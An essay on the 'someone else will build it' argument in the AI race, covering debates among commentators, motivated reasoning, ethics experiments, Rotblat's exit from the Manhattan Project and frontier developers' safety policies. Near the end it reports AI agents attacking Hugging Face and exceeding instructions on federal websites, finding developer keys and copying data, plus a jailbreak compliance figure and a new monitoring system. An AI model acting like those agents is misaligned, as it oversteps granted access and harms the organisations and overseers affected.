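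Alexander would prefer a global pause to Plan C but, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he thinks a pause probably won't happen. He objects to what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") because it would remove the careful people from the leading companies just when they would be needed for the fallback, Plan C. Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty makes a fallback necessary and considers this Alexander's best point. But he thinks that people who resign and explain why can help bring about a pause, and that reasonable forms of SURA would probably help Plan C too.

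Plan C depends on how long the lead is. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's will be less than a month. At the table's rate of half a point a month, that would add at most half a point of safety. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused together, they could use their lead over everyone else, which is probably longer. Plan C therefore needs cooperation almost as much as a negotiated pause does, though among fewer parties.

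Alexander compares his position to supporting Ukraine. He thinks countries should do everything they can to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask a good country already at war to surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this and offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow a government and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped one of the two militias should reward the other.

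The two analogies differ because a careful developer's superintelligence might endanger everyone, whereas a Ukrainian victory wouldn't. Alexander's argument needs *r* to be well below *R* in the formula. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, asks what anyone gains if Anthropic builds a system that kills everybody slightly earlier than OpenAI would have. Even a much smaller doubt about the careful company's safety matters. If its risk in the table were 18% instead of 12%, the benefit of displacing its rival would fall from 2.4 points to 0.6, and joining would do harm even if it sped up development by only four months.

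Amodei believes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that aligned AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right on both counts, a careful developer that builds a dangerously powerful system first could make it much less dangerous when a second developer does so. Mowshowitz thinks that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

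### The same argument about China

Governments apply the replacement argument to countries. Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The company's paper *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) makes the case more fully. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do much of that work for them. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Amodei likewise writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

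Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. When a US government centre used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results are good evidence of a difference in protection against misuse, but much weaker evidence about loss of control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

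Anthropic proposes to stay ahead mainly by holding China back. It wants the United States to enforce its limits on chip exports more strictly and to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them, but neither requires American developers to go faster.

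A long lead would make it easier to slow down. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without proper precautions and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks the United States will get further in safety talks if it is well ahead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic and the Treasury secretary disagree here. If nothing else matters once China is ahead, any use of the lead for safety looks too risky, however long the lead becomes.

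Distillation also complicates the claim that China won't pause. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close behind American companies partly by copying their models. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, and part of what American companies gain by hurrying goes to China.

Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical of the whole approach. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that with a "healthy lead" the United States could "cash in" some of it for alignment work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not start a war to prevent this, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. Aschenbrenner also worries about a permanent dictatorship in China, but an American monopoly on superintelligence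 could produce a dictator in the United States.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they quote the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Both may be right, since a government can subsidise an industry heavily without planning to build a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join a race if American leaders keep announcing one. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, takes a position between the two, supporting the export controls but rejecting the aggressive framing.

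### Everyone can claim to be the careful one

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Alexander's Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he calls "openly domineering and jingoistic". Despite their very different tones, he finds that the two plans make the same argument: AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. Buterin objects that any side can follow this rule, and that every side may sincerely believe it is the good one. He also cites Alexander's earlier praise for "asymmetric weapons", such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right, whereas a race to build AI rewards whoever is fastest.

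In the passage Pace quotes, Alexander replies that he too wants agreements that benefit everyone, and that his earlier writing never required the better side to surrender if it had tried to reach such an agreement and failed. This answer is fair but incomplete. Two companies can both claim to be careful when only one is, and outsiders can partly check by looking at their tests, their incidents and what they do when caution puts them at a disadvantage.

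Assessing one company at a time can still give the wrong answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began at least partly because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead. Suppose the figures in the left-hand column of the table apply to each of three companies, and each correctly concludes that joining alone would make the world 0.9 points safer. If their risks add up, the three together bring 9 points of risk. Their benefits would add up to 11.7 points only if they never displaced one another or repeated one another's research. If overlap reduces those benefits by more than 23%, the world is less safe with all three companies than with none.

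The belief that AI is inevitable reinforces itself in a similar way. Each company goes ahead because it expects the others to, which gives the others more reason to expect the same of it. Karpf writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Samin thinks the companies couldn't continue if the public understood the danger as well as specialists do.

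A defender can answer that a company has to act in the world as it is, where no such regulation exists yet. This answer has some force, but the replacement argument holds only if, without this company, someone else would build powerful AI about as soon and at least as dangerously, rather than just eventually. That is far from certain when one of the few organisations that can afford to compete at the front leaves.

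Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build the technology in order to do it more safely than others. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he argues that whoever takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei's proposals for binding laws are an attempt to do this, but Soares thinks Anthropic falls short, partly because its leaders are not fully frank with the public. He writes that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

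### Refusing together, and running on thin ice

Developers have options between racing and quitting for good, although these are often presented as the only two. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading developer stop its capability research and invite the others to follow. It would define the pause in its own terms, move the affected staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody joined. The company would risk a few months of its lead instead of its whole position. Fudenberg and Koh's example suggests that a leader can justify such a risk even if its rival probably won't respond.

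Irving concedes that this isn't simple. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A joint pause also has a legal problem. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. He still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

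Most of these arguments start by comparing AI development to an arms race. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, rejected that comparison in TIME in 2023. In an ordinary arms race, she wrote, a country that fails to arm loses, and one that gets far enough ahead can win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so even the country or company in front can lose by hurrying. Whether hurrying is a mistake depends, among other things, on how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how the others respond.

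She imagines a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person recognizes that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but reasons that Bob might sprint anyway, and "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

If a rival is only thinking about building dangerously powerful AI, a careful developer that races to build it first creates the danger it feared. If the rival is already building it, holding back won't protect anyone, but a second developer adds to the risk. Joining the race would help only if the careful developer could make others safer along the way, such as by identifying dangers or persuading the rival to slow down. Anthropic says that it is doing both. Its critics reply that rivals sped up when they noticed Anthropic competing with them.

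## How competition makes self-justification easy

Katja Grace's runner on the thin ice may be right about Bob. But the runner also wants the riches on the far shore, so it is hard to tell whether Bob is the reason for sprinting or only an excuse. Leading developers have the same problem, and they can slide into self-justification without anybody lying:

1. People at a company want to build the next model. They may be curious, they may expect to get rich, or they may think it will do a great deal of good.
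2. A rival gives them a reason that sounds unselfish. They can now say that they are building the model to keep it out of worse hands.
3. Nobody can test the reason before acting on it. The only way to learn what the rival would do if the company stopped is to stop. If the company goes ahead and the rival does too, this looks like confirmation, even if the rival was only responding.
4. Staff who reject the reason leave, and people who share their doubts don't apply.

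The last step can shift the balance of opinion within a company even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers think it should stop, and 40% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of the others. After two years, about 11 of the doubters and 57 of the others remain, so the doubters' share has fallen from 30% to 16%.

A developer with no rivals might want to go fast just as much, but it would have to justify its speed on other grounds, for example by arguing that AI might cure patients sooner.

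### How people come to believe what suits them

Psychologists call the general habit motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, which lead people to use the methods they think most appropriate for finding the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, which lead them to use the methods most likely to produce the particular answer they want.

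In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find one. They search their memory for supporting facts and don't notice that they would have found different facts if they had wanted the opposite answer. This gives them an "illusion of objectivity". A developer looking for such a justification can easily use the replacement argument, because it often does persuade neutral observers.

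Kunda also reports an old objection that a self-serving conclusion may come from what a person already believed rather than from what they want. Someone who has worked on AI for ten years may sincerely expect others to build dangerously powerful systems soon, and may have joined a leading developer for that reason. From the outside, this looks the same as motivated reasoning.

Motivated reasoning distorts what people believe about the facts, but people can also get the facts right and still excuse themselves too easily. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes how people switch off the self-reproach that normally keeps them to their own standards. They may present harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose, compare it with something worse, or shift responsibility to someone else. Bandura was writing mostly about war, terrorism and mass murder. AI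 developers have done nothing comparable, but people use the same methods to excuse much less serious conduct.

According to Bandura, a person who excuses harm by comparison judges that gentler options wouldn't work and that the harm will prevent more suffering than it causes. The replacement argument needs both judgments, because stopping must be useless and the rival must be worse. Bandura warns that people estimate threats very subjectively, and that "preference for violent options often biases judgment of gravity". A developer that wants to race may therefore overestimate how reckless its rivals are and then cite that recklessness as its reason to race.

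### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Even if a developer is right that someone else would build the same system, it is still a philosophical question whether that excuses building it. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's act hardly matters. He found this argument very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts mainly or entirely by their consequences, though most people don't take it very seriously when they think about particular cases.

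A related argument is that one person's contribution is too small to count. Glover answers it with the example of a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still all go hungry, though none of them would notice what any single bandit took. Glover's principle of divisibility assigns each bandit a share of the total harm, even when that share is too small to notice. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of human extinction can't dismiss that as negligible, since it amounts to eight million expected deaths.

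Divisibility doesn't settle cases of replacement, though. If another bandit would have replaced anyone who stayed home, the villagers lose the same number of beans either way.

Some replies accept that only consequences count. One is that a replacement rarely does exactly what the person who refused would have done. Another is that a refusal can influence other people even when it doesn't prevent the act. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". The first researcher to refuse may achieve nothing directly but make it easier for the tenth to refuse.

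Other replies drop that assumption. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), Pomona College's lecture notes on Glover's paper, explains that someone who cares about fairness thinks unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Followers of Immanuel Kant think people should do what is right regardless of what others will do. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping hide the company's losses, came to a similar view. He said Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this no more excused him than it would excuse a murderer.

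A person who keeps a strict rule against taking part may have to watch someone worse do the job. That might be tolerable in an ordinary fraud, but if the job is building a system that could kill everyone, having had no part in it would be little comfort. This is why many people who are frightened of AI find the replacement argument persuasive, and why it matters so much whether its factual claims are true.

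Someone who accepts the argument in some cases might still not want it widely known. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover's paper discusses keeping such reasoning secret, because people would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour.

### Experiments with mice and donations

Economists have tested how people use the excuse when the consequences are real. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave participants a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, knowing that a mouse would die if they reached a deal. Of the sellers, 72.2% were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded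 that markets erode moral values.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that people had decided once on their own but ten times in the market. They ran a new experiment to separate the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, or refuse the money and have the experimenters pay 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many were willing, at least once, to give up the surgery for 10 francs or less.

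| | One round | Ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition raised the share of people who gave in, while the market had almost no effect. Part of the increase arose because ten rounds give people ten chances to give in. When Bartling and colleagues instead used each person's median round, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, still well above 41%. Among people whose price changed between rounds, 89.5% would accept 10 francs or less when their price was lowest, but only 42.1% would when it was highest.

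A developer also has to decide whether to hold back each time it considers training or releasing a stronger model, so it can hold back nine times and still build the dangerous system on the tenth.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) studied the replacement argument itself in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. As before, they had 124 people each decide alone whether to agree to the killing of one mouse. They put another 128 people into groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone chose privately and at the same time, and anyone who agreed to the killing got €10. If even one person agreed, all eight mice died.

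Let the money be worth 1 to a participant, let *c* be the value of the mice on the same scale, and let *p* be the chance that the other seven all refuse. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*, because the mice then certainly die. Refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, because they may die anyway. Someone who looks only at consequences therefore takes the money if

*c* ≤ 1/*p*.

A person deciding alone (*p* = 1) would take €10 only if the mice were worth no more than €10 to them. A person who thought there was a 25% chance that everyone else would refuse would take it even if the mice were worth €40 to them.

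In the groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of those deciding alone, and every mouse in all 16 groups died. People took the money more often when they thought their choice was less likely to matter. From these answers, Falk and colleagues estimated that 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. The estimate assumes that people who care more about mice don't also expect more of others. By the same estimates, the result was as bad for the average participant as losing about €65, whereas they would have lost nothing if everyone had refused.

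A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer. The share who took the money was 39.7% among people deciding alone and 58.3% in groups, and it rose by 12.5 percentage points when the groups played again. In another version, people chose in turn and could see what those before them had done. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, almost everyone after them took the money. The people who went first took it 43.3% of the time in the first round and 76.7% in the second, after most of those who had declined it had seen the donation destroyed anyway.

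This is good evidence that the replacement argument changes what people do, but not that they deceive themselves. Participants greatly overestimated their chance of making a difference. The actual chance was about 0.2% in the first round of the donation experiment. Outside observers, whom the experimenters paid for accurate guesses, made about the same mistake. Most participants would have had a better excuse if they had known the truth. An honest belief in replacement can therefore lead people to cause harm without any motivated reasoning, and each person who acts on that belief makes it more accurate for everyone else.

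In both experiments, about 18% of those who were certain that their choice made no difference still turned down the money. A few may have misunderstood the rules, but most probably thought that killing the mice or destroying the donation was simply wrong.

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments to test whether people act more selfishly when somebody else would step in if they held back, and when that excuse stops working. An early version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people used the excuse when there was no social norm marking the selfish act as immoral, but not when there was one. The published version says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

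The caution seems right, because the excuse worked for killing mice and destroying a cancer donation, which most people disapprove of. A norm probably weakens the excuse without removing it. In AI, people broadly agree that nobody should help a customer make a biological weapon, but they don't agree that training a stronger model is wrong, and many admire the companies that do it. If the norm matters, the excuse should work much better for training a stronger model than for helping to make a biological weapon.

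### From the laboratory to a company

The participants in these experiments were mostly students making private choices over small sums. A chief executive has months to think, employs lawyers, acts in public and could die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, all of which should encourage care. But far more money is at stake, the harm is uncertain, and no developer has to watch a video of the victims dying, as participants in the mouse experiments did.

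Luetge and Rusch objected in a letter to *Science*, *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013), that the moral effects of real markets depend mostly on regulation, which the original mouse experiment left out. Falk and Szech replied that they had left it out deliberately, to get more general results. They suggested that traders learn from one another what is normal, share the guilt, and tell themselves that someone else would trade if they didn't. All three could happen among AI developers, but the objection still holds, because a law that bound every developer would make the excuse that someone else would do it anyway much weaker.

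The biggest difference between the group experiments and the AI race is how the harm arises. In the experiments, one person could cause all of it, so a single refusal almost never made a difference. In Gan's model of the AI race, one of three developers can cut the risk substantially by nearly stopping, even if the other two continue. Rivals can also see a developer stop and may respond, whereas participants who chose simultaneously couldn't see one another's choices. A leading developer is therefore less justified in using this excuse than a student in a group of eight.

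### The German bomb

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had a rival, Nazi Germany, at least as frightening as any AI company has today. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that nuclear fission might make such a bomb possible. The Independent quotes him as writing later that he was afraid someone would build one, and that "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He gradually found a reason to do it. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a passage in which Rotblat says he convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb. He never intended the Allied bomb to be used, even against Germany.

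The work took him to Los Alamos, the American laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that at a dinner there in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. It was also becoming clear that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. Rotblat was unhappy but, as he explains in an interview in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up their bomb project, "in fact a long time before". He resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

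For some of that time, the Allies were racing a rival that had already dropped out. They couldn't have known this at the start, and assuming the worst was reasonable in 1942. By the end of 1944 it no longer was, but nearly everyone carried on. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed on the Manhattan Project. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right, and wanted to see the test before debating how to use the bomb. Some argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

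Rotblat was describing all this forty years later, and the people he described had disagreed with him. Some of their reasons were good. The war with Japan was killing people every day, and in an interview at the National Security Archive, Rotblat himself said that Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many colleagues' minds about using the bomb. But Germany had been the main motive for many of them, and when that motive disappeared, they found another reason to do the same work.

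His colleagues also didn't hear his argument. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file of spying allegations against Rotblat. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure may have had little effect on others because they didn't know the real reason for it.

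### What developers and their staff say

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks why the leaders of AI companies go on building systems that they say could kill everyone. They can't be unaware of the danger, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in 2023. He suggests four other explanations, which may all be true at once:

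- They think someone else would do it anyway.
- They think humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first.
- They have a macho confidence that they can solve alignment in time.
- They respond to short-term commercial incentives.

Häggström admits that he is speculating about other people's minds, and his evidence is uneven. He supports the first explanation with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which echoes one by Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of Los Alamos. The second explanation fits how the companies began, since each was founded out of distrust of an earlier one. For the other two, he says that supporting quotations are easy to find but gives none. He adds that explaining the behaviour doesn't excuse it.

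David Krueger, an AI researcher outside the companies, gave Canadian parliamentarians a similar list, recorded on openparliament.ca: "If we don't do it, somebody else will", the desire to make a lot of money and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity. He rejects the idea that the companies' warnings are a publicity stunt. He thinks their leaders are desperate for someone to defuse the race but wrongly believe that nobody can. If he is right, they may be entirely sincere, and their mistake is the first of Bandura's two judgments, that the gentler option wouldn't work.

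People inside the companies know more, but their views affect whether they stay or leave, so neither group is representative. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost a critic and a competitor gained an experienced safety researcher. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, while Hubinger, who shares much of his fear, has stayed. Hubinger's public warnings suggest that he, at least, isn't adjusting his account of the danger to suit his employer.

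But employees have a financial reason to oppose a pause. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, an employee who owns 0.001% of the company has shares worth $12.5 million. If a long pause cut the valuation by a fifth, that employee would lose $2.5 million. In Kunda's account, such a person could sincerely try to be objective and still find the arguments against pausing a little more convincing. Status may matter as much as money. Only people at a few companies get to work with the strongest models, and the curiosity that kept physicists at Los Alamos is surely common among them.

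There is little direct evidence of how much shares and status change people's views of the risk, but some people have resisted the influence of both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares.

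### Telling a reason from an excuse

A belief can be both convenient and true. A doctor who earns more by operating may still be right that the patient needs surgery, and Anthropic may be right that its absence would leave the frontier to less careful companies. Critics have motives too, and so few people are disinterested that having a stake in the answer can't disqualify someone from giving one. May argues in *Why smart people make weak arguments* that writers and artists seize on poor arguments against AI because they feel threatened by it.

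Self-interest makes a statement less informative. Suppose a developer would say "our rivals won't stop" 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. A listener who thought it 50% likely should raise that only to about 54% after hearing the developer say it. An admission that hurts the speaker is more informative. If an employee would say "our safety methods don't work" 30% of the time if it were true but only 3% of the time if it were false, a listener who started at 50% should move to about 91%.

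A developer's actions can be more informative than its statements, and the first thing to check is whether it has named the facts that would make it stop. Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb depended on the German project, so he knew what news would remove that reason. Amodei's condition for stopping, a belief that nobody could build AI safely, is vaguer, because outsiders can't tell when a company has come to believe something. A promise to pause once an outside body confirmed that named rivals had paused would be much easier to check. The developer would still have to keep that promise when it became inconvenient, and developers have revised their own safety policies before.

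A developer that believes what it says about its rivals should also want to know whether they have changed. It would pay for good information about them and welcome news that one had slowed down. If the company names Google as the dangerous rival one year, OpenAI the next and China after that, but its plans stay the same, the rivals probably don't determine those plans. Each new rival may still be a real threat, as Japan was.

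A company's sacrifices for safety are evidence of sincerity when a company that was only making excuses wouldn't make them. Publishing a safety policy costs little and helps with recruitment, so a company making excuses might do it too. Holding back a finished model for four months, as Amodei says Anthropic did with Mythos, could mean giving up a good deal of revenue, although a company short of computing power gives up less by waiting.

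Outside evaluators help most if a developer's staff expect them from the start. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and showed less bias, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. An evaluator who arrives after a developer has decided to release a model may get a polished defence of the decision. If the staff had expected the evaluator all along, they might have decided differently. The evaluator also needs to examine the developer's claim about its rivals, not just the model, because a developer could test its own system honestly and still be rushing to beat a rival that had stopped.

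## Promises to hold back and what became of them

Joseph Rotblat knew what news would make him leave the bomb project. The leading developers have tried to write down something similar for their models, in published safety policies that set out when they would hold back. Such a policy has three parts:

1. A capability threshold, such as a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon.
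2. A safeguard that the developer must have once a model reaches the threshold, such as filters on its answers or better protection against theft.
3. A duty to stop training the model, or not to release it, if the safeguard is missing.

The duty to stop gives a developer a commercial reason to build safeguards early, because it can't train or sell its next model until they are ready. Without that duty, the policy only describes the safeguards the developer would like to have.

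Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the Critical level until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had already reached that level, but the company did not confirm this. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

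The developer sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. The law does little to limit this. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety policies and follow them, but a developer can change its policy if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

### What each policy permits if a rival goes ahead

A promise to stop is hardest to keep when a competitor has the same capability and no safeguards. The three largest developers have all reserved the option not to stop in that case.

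| Developer and policy | What it may do if a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Continue | It promises to delay only if it believes both that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Lower its own requirements | It must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
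| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Decide not to adopt some safeguards | It treats these safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, and outsiders could at least check whether it had announced a change. Anthropic's promise depends on its being ahead. Such a promise would not bind a developer in second place, and one in first place could doubt that its lead was significant. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

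These clauses put the replacement argument into company policy, but the argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already download a rival's model that writes good attack software, a second such model may add little to what they can do. But if two developers each have a system with an independent 2% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 4%. The rival's recklessness doesn't make the second system safer, so a clause that lets a developer relax its protection against misuse shouldn't automatically let it relax its control over its own models.

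The clauses can also trigger one another. One careless release might lead a second developer to lower its requirements, which would give a third better grounds for lowering its own. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival slows this process but sets no minimum level of protection.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic promised in its first policy, published in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise was never quite absolute, and in October 2024 the company added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. It said it would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

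In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. A company may have good technical reasons for such a change, but outsiders will find them hard to believe when the company makes the change days before a deadline.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors went ahead. The company also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model was above or below a threshold, and that some of the safeguards for the most capable models, such as security against the best-funded states, were probably beyond any single company. It added that governments had not adopted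 the regulation it had hoped its policy would encourage. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals against which the public could judge it.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he understood the change but took it as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up. He worried that, without clear thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

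Anthropic's point about impossible safeguards has some merit, since nobody gains from a promise that everyone expects the company to break. But a duty to stop matters mostly when the safeguards are missing and rivals are carrying on, and that is the case in which Anthropic withdrew it. Stopping requires no sacrifice when the safeguards are ready, and little when rivals have stopped too. The best defence of the change is that the 2024 exception had already made the promise unreliable in the case that matters, so the new version more accurately describes what the company would do.

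OpenAI has had two clauses about competitors, with opposite effects. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls one of them the "Assist Clause". It appears in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, and says that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But Felstead writes that "no goalposts exist", and the clause doesn't explain which projects would qualify or who would estimate the chance.

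In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that permits it to loosen its safeguards in response to a careless rival, whereas its Charter would have it step aside for a careful one. OpenAI presented its conditions for loosening them as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the same revision had quietly cut back a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose.

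OpenAI's public position became more cautious in 2026, after its agents had attacked other companies. In September, Altman backed pacing and accepted that it would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improved, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This proposal is stricter than the 2025 clause, but it is meant for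 all developers, and OpenAI has not promised to follow it if the others refuse.

### OpenAI's pauses

Both companies made some sacrifice to hold back in 2026. OpenAI halted training twice in three months, in July after the attack on Hugging Face and again in September (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The September halt came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, the agents found developer keys for government data. In another, they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

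The most detailed account, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026, in Chinese), reports that in the first pause OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. By mid-August it had resumed some of this work, but its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company requires the system for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

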